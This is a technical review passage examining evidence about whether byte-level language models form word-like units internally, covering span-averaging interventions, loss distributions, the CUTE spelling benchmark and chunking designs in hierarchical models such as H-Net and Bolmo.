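The training on averaged groups follows *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026). Each input is the average of four consecutive embeddings, and the model predicts which four bytes come next, but not their order. This lets it process more text per update, but a model trained only this way produces nonsense. Wang and colleagues therefore switched to ordinary next-byte prediction for the remaining 70% of updates.

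The embeddings for longer sequences give each position information about the bytes just before it. At byte $x_i$, the input vector is

$$e_i = \frac{1}{5}\left[E(x_i) + \sum_{n=5}^{8} E_n\big(\mathrm{Hash}(x_{i-n+1},\dots,x_i)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the ordinary vector for the byte. The other four are vectors for the last five, six, seven and eight bytes. A hash function assigns each sequence to one of 32,768 entries in a table, so many sequences share an entry.

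The convolutions are in the model's Gated DeltaNet layers, which keep a running summary of the text instead of attending to individual positions. Each convolution mixes a position with the 15 before it. Every fourth layer uses standard attention, and the rest are Gated DeltaNet.

### Attention while copying words without spaces

In their first test, Wang and colleagues gave the model an instruction to copy a string, followed by the string and its copy. The strings were ten six-word phrases, such as "quiet birds cross ocean waves daily", with the spaces removed. At the position before each copied byte, they recorded the model's attention to each byte of the original, averaged over phrases and heads.

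In the middle layers, attention maps show vertical stripes. The model attends mainly to a few positions near the ends of words, and returns to the same position while it predicts several bytes in a row. A token induction head working on bytes would move through the original one byte at a time, which would produce a diagonal line. Concept induction heads in Llama 2 also tend to attend to the last token of a word. The stripes also appeared when Wang and colleagues separated the words with spaces, vertical bars, semicolons or the word "and".

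We would expect this if the model gathers each word at its last byte and then reads it from there, but the input design could also make word ends stand out without any assembly by the layers. Every word in the test has exactly five letters, and five bytes is the shortest sequence with its own embedding. At the "s" of "birds", the last five bytes are "birds", so the input vector includes a term for the complete word before the first layer runs. At the "d", the last five bytes are "tbird", which would rarely occur in ordinary text.

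The layers must still process this information, because the table entry for "birds" is shared with other sequences and the model has to learn to attend to it. The stripes in the middle layers show that the model does learn this, but not that it would develop the same pattern from single bytes.

Longer words would make a better test, since no embedding covers a word of nine or more letters. Another option is to run the same test on a model without the extra embeddings. Wang and colleagues trained such models to compare their losses, but report attention maps only for the model with both the embeddings and the early training on groups.

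### Averaging the bytes of each span

In the second test, Wang and colleagues intervened in the model's computation without retraining it. They divided each prompt into spans averaging about four bytes and made some of the layers process one vector per span instead of one per byte.

To choose the spans, they ran a separate byte model with 200 million parameters over the prompt and started a new span at each of the bytes it predicted worst. They set the threshold so that the number of spans was about a quarter of the number of bytes. At the first of the selected layers, they averaged the hidden states in each span $P_j$:

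$$z_j = \frac{1}{|P_j|}\sum_{i \in P_j} h_i$$

The selected layers then ran on the shorter sequence of averages. Let $\Delta_j$ be the total change these layers made to the vector for span $j$. Wang and colleagues added the changes back to the original byte states:

$$h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \Delta_{m(i)}$$

Here $m(i)$ is the number of spans that have ended by byte $i$, including one that ends at that byte. Each byte therefore receives the change from the most recently completed span, and bytes before the end of the first span receive none. For example, if the text "big dogs" consists of the spans "big" and " dogs", the bytes receive these changes:

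| Byte | b | i | g | space | d | o | g | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | none | none | from "big" | from "big" | from "big" | from "big" | from "big" | from " dogs" |

The "d" can't receive the change from " dogs", because that average includes letters that come after the "d".

Wang and colleagues applied the averaging to many ranges of layers and tested the model on nine tests of spelling, knowledge and image understanding. Averaging in the early layers substantially reduced performance. Performance began to recover when the range started around layer 17, and it stayed close to normal on all the tests when the range was layers 21 to 27, a quarter of the model's layers. The same procedure badly damaged a subword model of similar size at almost every range.

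So the late layers of the byte model don't need a separate vector for each byte of the prompt. This is stronger evidence than the attention maps, because averaging changes the hidden states those layers receive. The result is also surprising, because the layers had never processed averaged hidden states at that depth.

However, the intervention is milder than the figure of a quarter suggests. The model stores each byte's own state $h_i$ and restores it before layer 28, which can attend to every byte separately. This may be why the model still does well on spelling tasks, where it normally scores 99.6%. Every fourth layer is an attention layer, and Wang and colleagues show an attention map for layer 24, so that is probably the only layer between 21 and 27 that attends to individual positions. The model also averages only the prompt's text, so each byte of its answer still has its own vector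 in every layer.

Some of the tests are not very sensitive either. In Wang and colleagues' standard evaluation, the byte model scores 35.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options. Guessing would score 25%, which is 70% of the model's normal score.

### Whether the spans match the model's own units

To show that the large model forms local units, the test would have to show that the choice of spans matters. Wang and colleagues took the spans from the small model's prediction errors, not from the large model's attention or hidden states. The two models probably make large errors on similar bytes, but the small model's spans may not match the large model's units.

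As with Yang and colleagues' masking of attention between letters, a simple control would keep the span lengths and shift the boundaries by a byte or two, but Wang and colleagues don't report one for this test. Kallini and colleagues' random deletions served as a similar control for ByT5, and the choice of positions did affect the loss there.

The averaging is also an indirect test of the copying result. If the last byte of a word holds a vector for the whole word, the natural way to shorten the sequence would be to keep only that byte's state, since averaging dilutes it with the states of the earlier letters. Comparing the two methods would show whether the information is concentrated at the last byte or spread across the span.

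Another possible explanation for the model's tolerance is its early training on groups. For nearly a third of its updates, the byte model received averages of four neighbouring bytes, similar to the averages of about four bytes used in the later test. The subword model never had this training. The early training averaged input embeddings in fixed groups, whereas the test averages hidden states from layer 20 in groups of varying length, and a long period of ordinary training came in between. The similarity is still close enough that the test should also be run on a byte model without the early training, or a subword model with it. Wang and colleagues trained smaller models of both kinds for their loss comparisons.

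The comparison with the subword model is also uneven because a group of four tokens covers much more text than a group of four bytes. A subword token averages about 4.6 bytes, so four cover about 18 bytes, or roughly three English words. Averaging the hidden states of three words discards distinctions that almost any task requires. In the byte model, a group of four usually covers only part of a word, and the shortened sequence is about as long as the subword model's usual input. A fairer test would average about 18 bytes at a time in the byte model. The current comparison can't show that byte-level training makes a model better at forming units.

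### Whether the late layers need the prompt at all

Averaging may do little harm in late layers because those layers no longer do much with the prompt. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found evidence of this in ordinary subword models. They gave Llama 3.1 70B maths problems, skipped one layer at all positions up to a chosen point, and measured how the computation changed at later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on those later positions, except for a few layers at the top.

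A related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B replaced the hidden state of one token at a time with an uninformative average. In the two prompts shown, replacements in the second half of the model hardly affected the answer, apparently because the model had already collected the information it needed from those tokens. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar underuse of the later layers across different sizes and training methods, mainly in Qwen2.5 models.

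If Wang and colleagues' byte model works the same way, averaging the prompt from layer 21 onward would do little harm whatever the spans represent. The result would then show that the model no longer uses the prompt by that depth, not that it computes with local units.

The subword model's failure is some evidence against this explanation. Its late layers evidently use details of the prompt, since averaging those details damaged its performance. The two models have nearly the same architecture, so the byte model's late layers may use such details too. But the subword model lost much more detail, because each average covered over four times as much text.

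A direct control would skip layers 21 to 27 at the prompt's positions, by setting every $\Delta_j$ to zero, and leave the answer's positions unchanged. If performance stayed near normal, how these layers process the spans could not be important. If performance fell, the averaged vectors would have to be supporting computation that the model needs. Wang and colleagues do not report this control.

Results from other models can't replace it, because tolerance varies too much between models. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) deleted a quarter of the layers from several subword models and fitted a linear map to compensate. With one of the methods they tested, which deletes the layers that change the hidden state least, Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score fell only from 68.4% to 67.1%, but Qwen3 1.7B's fell from 63.5% to 36.1%. The smaller model lost 7 of its 28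 layers, the same number that Wang and colleagues restricted to averages.

Su and colleagues' intervention is harsher because it removes the layers for the answer as well as the prompt. The measured damage also depends heavily on the test. The version of Llama that kept almost all its accuracy on MMLU fell from 79.7% to 59.3% on ARC-Easy, and its language-modelling performance became much worse. Wang and colleagues report task scores for their averaging test but not the loss on ordinary text, which might show damage that the task scores don't.

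### Where the byte model's losses fall

Wang and colleagues' third line of evidence concerns how hard each byte is to predict. They measured loss in bits per byte and, for the subword model, divided each token's loss equally among its bytes. On the same 2 megabytes of text, the two models had very different distributions:

| Loss | Share of bytes, byte model | Share of bytes, subword model |
|---|---|---|
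| below 0.001 bits | 23.3% | 1.5% |
| below 0.1 bits | 56.6% | 16.3% |
| above 4 bits | 7.4% | 2.4% |
| above 8 bits | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The byte model's loss is near zero on more than half of the bytes and very high on a small share. The subword model has fewer bytes at both extremes. When Wang and colleagues averaged the byte model's losses within each of the subword model's tokens, most of this difference disappeared.

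This follows largely from the arithmetic of probabilities. The probability of a word is the product of the probabilities of its letters, each given the ones before it, so the losses add up:

$$-\log_2 p(\text{girl}) = -\log_2 p(\text{g}) - \log_2 p(\text{i}\mid\text{g}) - \log_2 p(\text{r}\mid\text{gi}) - \log_2 p(\text{l}\mid\text{gir})$$

In the eight-word example used earlier to explain Elman's result, a byte-level model has a loss of 3 bits on the "g" of "girl" and 0 on the other letters, an average of 0.75 bits per byte. A model that predicts "girl" in one step also has a loss of 3 bits, which gives the same average over the four letters. Any two models that predict text about equally well should therefore have similar loss distributions after this averaging, whatever happens in their hidden states.

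The choice of groups matters. When Wang and colleagues averaged over fixed groups of four bytes instead of the tokenizer's groups, more bytes kept a loss near zero and fewer had a very high loss. This is probably because a fixed group can fall entirely within the predictable end of a long word, whereas a token usually starts at or near a point where the text is hard to predict. Very short tokens, such as punctuation marks, would also keep a high loss because they have few or no other bytes to average it with.

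Tokenizer boundaries tend to fall where the byte model's loss jumps. Three tokenizers gave similar results, but Wang and colleagues found that these tokenizers mostly share the same boundaries anyway. The finding is better evidence of where text becomes unpredictable than of what the model represents. It also isn't independent evidence for the spans in the averaging test, because Wang and colleagues chose those spans by looking for high-loss bytes.

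The same caution applies to their experiment on faster text generation. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes the next tokens and a larger one checks several of them at once. Wang and colleagues simulated this on existing text by counting how many tokens in a row the two models' top predictions agreed on. With a small model of 200 million parameters, the byte models averaged 9.5 tokens per check and the subword models 2.8. The byte models' count is 3.4 times as high, but each of their tokens is a single byte, and the text accepted per check came to about 9.5 bytes in both cases.

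Wang and colleagues also measured the losses of the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net, two hierarchical models that group bytes into chunks for their middle layers. In these models, between 56% and 59% of bytes had a loss below 0.1 bits, compared with 56.6% in the flat model. Models with and without built-in chunks can therefore have almost the same distribution of losses, so the distribution can't show which units a model computes with.

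## What the designed units still determine

Even when a model assembles words inside its layers, its input units still affect how easily it can work with spelling, how much text fits into its context window and how much computation it spends on each word. Some models also have a built-in word or chunk level, but researchers know less about what its vectors represent than the name can suggest.

### Swapping letters and swapping words

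The CUTE benchmark (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tests whether models can manipulate spelling. A model may have to add an "l" after every "t" in "little", which gives "litltlle", or swap "is" and "fun" in "It is fun." Most tasks have a letter version and a word version, which helps separate trouble with spelling from trouble following the instruction.

Wang and colleagues tested their 1-billion-parameter models on CUTE after fine-tuning both on similar tasks:

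| Task | Subword model | Byte model |
|---|---|---|
| Swap words in a sentence | 97.5% | 98.0% |
| Swap letters in a word | 9.6% | 99.6% |
| Swap letters in a random string | 73.1% | 100% |
| Spell out a word | 68.6% | 99.8% |
| Spell out a random string | 99.6% | 100% |

The random strings help explain the subword model's failure. A string such as "bdj" is unlikely to have its own vocabulary entry, so the tokenizer probably splits it into single letters or very short pieces. The model can then swap letters most of the time, so it has learned the operation but has trouble accessing the letters in ordinary words.

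A subword model has some information about the letters in its tokens, since it can spell out most words. But to swap letters, it must also write a string whose tokens may be completely different from those of the original. The subword and byte-level models differ in both their input and output units, so comparing them can't show how much of the difficulty comes from reading the input and how much from writing the output.

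Larger subword models are only a little better at swapping letters. Accuracy rises from 4.0% at 200 million parameters to 18.0% at 3 billion, while the smallest byte model reaches 99.5%.

Results in Amharic also suggest that the units matter more than the amount of training. Edman and Fraser (2026) point out in *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling* that some subword models score almost 100% in Amharic on a multilingual version of the benchmark, although they had hardly any Amharic training text. These models' tokenizers typically have no merges for the Amharic script, so the models receive it as bytes.

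Reading bytes does not guarantee a high score, however. In *Byte Latent Transformer*, Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that reads bytes but groups them into chunks for most of its layers. It spelled out words correctly 99.9% of the time but swapped letters correctly only 11.5% of the time. It swapped whole words correctly only 21% of the time, so some of the difficulty must lie in swapping itself. These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, whose models were trained on similar tasks.

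### Context and computation

Smaller units can also make a text harder to predict. Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026) prove this in *Effective Context in Transformers* for sequences in which each symbol depends only on a fixed number $k$ of earlier symbols. They replace every symbol with $M$ smaller ones, a step they call fragmentation. This loses no information, and the predictor's window becomes $M$ times as long, so it nominally covers the same history.

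In their example, the symbols a, b, c and d become the bit pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the predictor's window contains only the last three bits, 101. If the window ends between two symbols, the last two bits are a complete "b" and the next bit starts a new symbol. If the window ends inside a symbol, the first two bits are a complete "c" and the next bit finishes a "c" or a "d". The predictor's input is the same in both cases, so its prediction has to be the same too.

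Suppose, for illustration, that the next bit is 1 with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, and that both cases are equally common. The best single prediction for both cases is then 50%, with an average loss of 1 bit. A predictor with access to its position within the symbol would lose 0.47 bits on average.

For a window of $w$ original symbols, Fesharaki and colleagues show that the total extra loss per symbol is

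$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frag}}(Mw) - \mathcal{L}(w) = D + M \cdot I(\Theta;\, X_\Theta \mid C)$$

$D$ is the loss from history that the window cuts off when it starts in the middle of a symbol. $D$ disappears when $w$ is larger than $k$. The second term measures how much knowing the position $\Theta$ within a symbol would help predict the next fragment $X_\Theta$, given the fragments $C$ in the window. This term can remain no matter how long the model trains.

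Fesharaki and colleagues suggest that this may explain why byte-level models such as ByT5 lag behind subword models. The effect is probably small in a modern byte model that reads English, because spaces mark where words begin, UTF-8 uses different values for the first and later bytes of a character, and a window of thousands of bytes contains many such clues.

Grouping symbols into tokens has the opposite effect, because it lets a short window cover more text. Fesharaki and colleagues generated a sequence of bits, each dependent on the previous 12. A transformer that read single bits needed a window of 12 to reach the lowest possible loss, but one that read tokens needed fewer positions. Their guarantee depends on how reliably a window of tokens covers enough text, not just on average token length, because a window that falls on a run of very short tokens covers much less history than usual.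 This matters for languages such as Odia, which some tokenizers cut into very short tokens.

Units also determine how much computation a given text receives. In tests by Wang and colleagues, byte models had a lower loss than subword models with the same number of parameters, but a higher loss at the same training compute. When the researchers ran a subword model's layers four times in a row with the same weights, most of the gap at equal size disappeared. The byte models' lower loss therefore seems to come largely from the extra computation that their longer sequences receive.

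### How hierarchical models choose their chunks

Hierarchical byte models are designed to avoid most of that computation. A small encoder reads the bytes, a much larger middle network processes one vector per chunk, and a small decoder converts the output back to bytes. The main designs differ in how they divide the bytes into chunks.

The Byte Latent Transformer uses a separate byte-level language model, usually with 100 million parameters, to measure how uncertain the next byte is. The entropy at byte $i$ is

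$$H_i = -\sum_v p(v \mid x_{<i}) \log p(v \mid x_{<i})$$

where the sum runs over all possible bytes $v$. In one version, a new chunk starts wherever $H_i$ exceeds a threshold. In the other, it starts wherever the entropy rises by more than a set amount from one byte to the next. Pagnoni and colleagues choose the threshold to produce a desired average chunk length, such as 4.5 or 8 bytes. The entropy doesn't depend on what the next byte turns out to be, so the model can apply the same rule while it generates text.

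These chunks need not match words or names. In a sentence that ends with "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin", "G" is one chunk and "eorge R.R. Martin" is another. The small model's predictions are uncertain at the "G" and at the next letter, but the rest of the name is easy to predict. Chunks also depend on the preceding text, and they grow longer in repetitive passages such as multiple-choice questions, where the small model's predictions become more certain.

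H-Net learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, compute a boundary score at byte $t$ from the encoder's states at that byte and the one before:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{q_t \cdot k_{t-1}}{\lVert q_t \rVert\,\lVert k_{t-1} \rVert}\right)$$

Here $q_t$ and $k_{t-1}$ are learned linear transformations of the two states. The fraction is their cosine similarity, so the score is 0 if they point in the same direction, 0.5 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite. A new chunk starts wherever the score is at least 0.5.

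The middle network receives only the encoder's states at these boundary bytes. The encoder reads from left to right, so if a boundary falls on the space after a word, the state there can summarise that word. An extra loss term pushes the model towards a target number of chunks, and the ordinary prediction loss helps determine where the boundaries fall.

On English text, an H-Net with one level of chunks placed its boundaries mostly at spaces, although its training did not specify this. In a version with two levels, the first level also kept the first few letters of each word, and the second often merged words into short phrases like "such as" and "the backbone".

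In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) started from a subword model, Olmo 3 7B. They first froze its transformer layers and trained new byte-level parts around them. The boundary predictor learned to copy the subword tokenizer's boundaries. The encoder learned to produce chunk vectors that, after four layers, gave the same hidden states as the original token embeddings. The decoder learned to give the bytes of each token the same total probability that the original model gave that token. Minixhofer and colleagues then trained all the parts together.

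Bolmo's boundary formula is similar to H-Net's but compares each byte with the next one instead of the previous one. For example, a model that has read only "flower" can't determine whether the word will be "flowers" or "flowerbed", and if it ends the chunk only after reading the "b", the chunk is "flowerb". With one byte of lookahead, it can end the chunk after "flower". The predictor quickly matched the tokenizer's boundaries with over 99% accuracy. During generation the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts the boundaries along with the bytes.

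### Which layers need access to every byte

Bolmo scored 78.6% on CUTE, while Minixhofer and colleagues report 56.9% for the subword model Olmo 3. The comparison is uneven because Bolmo's conversion data included CUTE-style examples. Edman and Fraser report 72.9% for Olmo 3, possibly for a version trained further on the same data. At about 1 billion parameters, the two versions of H-Net scored 17.4% and 24.2%, both below the 27.5% of the subword model OLMo 2.

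These models differ in size, training data and architecture, so we can't tell from their scores whether the chunks are responsible for the differences. Edman and Fraser therefore trained a set of small models from scratch and varied only which parts ran on every byte. In these models, the word-level attention and MLPs run only at spaces and similar characters, where they add their output to the residual stream.

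Edman and Fraser trained 12-layer models with roughly 100 million parameters on 1 billion words. They then trained one copy of each model further on CUTE examples alone and another on general text with 1% CUTE examples. They also measured general ability with three standard tests: easy science questions, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage.

| Layers, from input to output | Trained on CUTE only | Trained with 1% CUTE | CUTE average | General tests |
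|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 byte | 94.0 | 31.2 | 62.6 | 41.2 |
| 1 byte, 6 word, 5 byte | 78.5 | 23.0 | 50.8 | 37.7 |
| 5 byte, 6 word, 1 byte | 16.6 | 27.4 | 22.0 | 40.5 |
| 2 byte, 8 word, 2 byte | 27.1 | 14.0 | 20.5 | 40.5 |
| 1 byte, 10 word, 1 byte | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 39.8 |
| the same, with attention at every byte | 64.0 | 23.9 | 44.0 | 39.7 |
| the same, with MLPs at every byte | 1.4 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 39.2 |
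| 12 subword | 35.5 | 23.1 | 29.3 | 42.4 |

The model with ten word-level layers almost completely fails on CUTE but does nearly as well as the all-byte model on the general tests. Scores on those tests can differ only a little at this scale, since guessing would give an average of about 25.

Attention matters more than the MLPs because the model has to move letters between positions. To write the third letter of a changed word, it must fetch letters of the original mid-word. In the model with ten word-level layers, only the first and last layers can do this. An MLP at every byte doesn't help, because it can transform only the information already at its position. Restoring attention at every byte solves only part of the problem. After training on CUTE alone, that model spelled out 98.6% of words but swapped letters correctly only 31.7% of the time, compared with 95.4% for the all-byte model.

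At this size, it is less clear where the byte-level layers should go. Edman and Fraser's summary lists an average score of 26.4 for a model with six word-level layers in the middle and 12.7 for one that interleaves byte-level and word-level layers, but their task-by-task results have the two scores swapped.

The 24-layer models have about 400 million parameters and trained on 4 billion words. Most of the hierarchical ones score much better on CUTE than their 12-layer counterparts:

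| Layers, from input to output | Trained on CUTE only | Trained with 1% CUTE | CUTE average | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 byte | 97.5 | 55.8 | 76.6 | 1.0 |
| 11 byte, 12 word, 1 byte | 91.7 | 51.2 | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| 12 byte and 12 word, interleaved | 95.9 | 43.1 | 69.5 | 1.5 |
| 6 byte, 12 word, 6 byte | 94.3 | 40.7 | 67.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 byte, 12 word, 11 byte | 96.3 | 30.5 | 63.4 | 1.5 |
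| 6 byte and 18 word, interleaved | 91.8 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 2.0 |
| 5 byte, 18 word, 1 byte | 91.4 | 38.7 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 byte, 18 word, 3 byte | 91.6 | 26.4 | 59.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 byte, 18 word, 5 byte | 92.0 | 17.8 | 54.9 | 2.0 |
| 24 subword | 46.4 | 33.1 | 39.7 | 3.2 |

All the hierarchical models in this table can learn to manipulate letters if they train on little else. The differences are much larger when CUTE examples make up only 1% of the data. The model with 1, 18 and 5 layers, which most resembles the Byte Latent Transformer and Bolmo, then scores 17.8, and the all-byte model scores 55.8. On the general tests, these two models again have nearly equal averages, 46.0 and 45.8.

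The total failure of the 12-layer model with ten word-level layers is therefore not typical of hierarchical models. That model had only two byte-level layers, while every hierarchical model at the larger size has at least six. Edman and Fraser also tried replacing some layers with ones that run attention at every byte but MLPs only at word positions. These models averaged between 62.9 and 67.8, so this design may keep some access to spelling with less compute.

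The all-byte models also do more computation on the same text, which could explain part of their lead. It can't easily explain all of it, because the 12-layer all-byte model used about an eighth of the compute of the 24-layer all-byte model and still averaged 62.6, higher than two of the 24-layer models with 18 word-level layers.

Chunks clearly help a model predict ordinary text when training compute is fixed. When Hwang and colleagues trained their smaller models with equal compute, a flat byte transformer had a loss of 0.859 bits per byte and an H-Net with one level of chunks had 0.755.

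Edman and Fraser recommend interleaving the two kinds of layer if a designer needs the speed of a hierarchy. They cite a gain of 55.4 points between their two model sizes, but that figure depends on the conflicting labels and would be about 42 points if the labels were reversed, slightly less than the gain for the models with the word-level layers in the middle. The 24-layer results support interleaving without this comparison, at least among models with 18 word-level layers. All these experiments used English and chunks that end at spaces, so they don't show how learned boundaries would affect the results.

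### Whether a word-level layer holds one word per vector

A layer that runs once per word is not necessarily better at handling words. After training on CUTE alone, the 12-layer model with eight word-level layers inserted letters correctly 76.1% of the time and swapped them correctly 36.7% of the time, but it scored 0% on both inserting and swapping words. Tasks with words require longer answers, and swapping words was harder for the all-byte model too, so these results don't show that word-level layers make a model worse with words. They do show that researchers have to test what word-level layers can do, because the name only describes where the layers run.

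The same distinction applies to the vectors. Suppose a model with whitespace chunks reads the name "Star Wars". The word-level layers run at the space after "Star" and again at the space after "Wars". If the model assembles the name as subword models seem to, its vectors would change roughly like this:

| Stage | At the space after "Star" | At the space after "Wars" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | a space | a space |
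| After the byte-level encoder | "Star" | mainly "Wars" |
| After word-level attention | "Star" and its context | "Wars" and information about "Star" |
| After later word-level MLPs | "Star" and its context | the film series "Star Wars" |

The name "Star Wars" has two chunks, so the model still has to join them to represent the film series as a unit. Once it has, the vector at "Wars" represents the whole name, even though the layer is still "word-level". The word-level layers would therefore contain vectors for units of different sizes, and the design does not distinguish between them.

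Part of the joining could happen before the middle network runs. In the Byte Latent Transformer's encoder, each byte can attend to a window of preceding bytes that extends across chunk boundaries, so the vector for "Wars" could already contain information about "Star".

Other ways of choosing chunks change where the model has to join pieces, but it still has to join them. In the Byte Latent Transformer, the chunk "eorge R.R. Martin" covers parts of three words, yet the model still has to connect it with the "G". Bolmo copies a subword tokenizer's boundaries, so a rare word that the tokenizer would split into several pieces still reaches the middle layers as several chunks. The second level of an H-Net might merge "Star Wars" into one chunk, but it isn't guaranteed to.

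A brief search found no published probes of chunk vectors in these models, so the account of "Star Wars" is an inference from subword models. Bolmo offers the strongest support for this inference. In the first part of its training, its middle layers are exactly those of Olmo 3, and the chunk vectors produce nearly the same hidden states as the original embeddings. Those layers should therefore join chunks in the same way they join tokens.

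A test by Minixhofer and colleagues suggests that Bolmo's layers remained compatible with Olmo 3's after the later training. They subtracted the base model's transformer weights from those of an Olmo 3 version trained to follow instructions, then added the difference to Bolmo. Without any further training, Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test rose from 31.1% to 67.4%, compared with 66.9% for the Olmo version. Adding the difference would probably have worked much less well if Bolmo's layers had come to use very different representations.

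The inference is weaker for the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net, which usually train from scratch. Their encoders might join more of a name before it reaches the middle layers, or their chunks might match names more often. Activation patching could test this. For example, a researcher could take two sentences that share the chunk "Wars", one about "Star Wars" and one about the "Punic Wars", and copy the chunk's vector from the first to the second at each layer in turn. If later predictions shifted from Rome to films only when the researcher copied the vector at the third middle layer or above, the model would be joining the name there. If they shifted when the researcher copied it at the encoder, the name would have formed before the middle network.

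### Reading the levels in an audit

An auditor may want to find where a model represents a particular person, product or subject. In a hierarchical model, assuming that the encoder represents letters and the middle represents words or concepts could mislead the auditor in several ways.

An auditor who examines the vector for "Wars" as it enters the middle network might find only information about armed conflict and conclude that the model doesn't recognise the film series. Information about the films could appear at the same position a few layers later. A tool that searches for "George R.R. Martin" one chunk at a time could miss the name because its first letter is in a separate chunk. Testing whether the model depends on a name may require removing information about it from several chunks, because later positions may already have copied that information.

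An auditor who reads only the middle layers could also miss information that affects the output. In both the Byte Latent Transformer and H-Net, the decoder receives the encoder's byte-level states directly, as well as the middle network's output. Even if a probe can't find a word's spelling in its chunk vector, the model may still get the spelling from those byte-level states.

Chunk boundaries don't reliably indicate meaning either. Hwang and colleagues present H-Net's boundaries as evidence that it discovers semantically coherent units, but they show this only through visualisations of example texts. "Such as" is a plausible unit, but "the backbone" may just be a common sequence of article and noun. Hwang and colleagues attribute the boundaries after the first few letters of words to predictability, since the rest of a word is usually easy to guess. Minixhofer and colleagues question whether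 human ideas of coherence should guide the design of language models at all.

Even so, a model with built-in levels can give an auditor a better starting point than a flat byte model. The boundaries in a hierarchical model are part of its computation, so an auditor can read exactly which bytes share a chunk and which positions the middle network processes. In a flat model, auditors have to find the units by experiment, and the spans they test may not match the units the model uses.

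There is also good evidence that the choice of boundaries affects how well these models predict text. Hwang and colleagues trained two models with the same architecture and an average of six bytes per chunk. The model with boundaries at spaces had a loss of 0.755 bits per byte, and the one with a boundary after every sixth byte had a loss of 0.780. Splitting at spaces therefore works better than splitting at fixed intervals with the same average chunk length, although this doesn't show that each chunk vector represents exactly one word.

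Learned boundaries help less in English than in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Among the larger models in English, an H-Net with one learned level had a loss of 0.728, compared with 0.726 for the version that used spaces, and the version with two learned levels did better, at 0.715. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-level H-Net scored 66.3%, the version that used space-like characters 62.9% and a subword transformer 59.9%.

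But chunks do not always beat separate bytes. In a comparison across languages, *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) reports that a pure byte-level model had the best and most consistent results, ahead of the chunked models, while a model with a tokenizer did poorly on average.

An auditor can use the visible boundaries without assuming that they enclose units of meaning. The boundaries narrow the search to a limited number of vectors, and patching those vectors at successive layers can show which ones carry a name and at which layers. The auditor would also have to patch the direct route from the encoder to the decoder, especially for questions about spelling.
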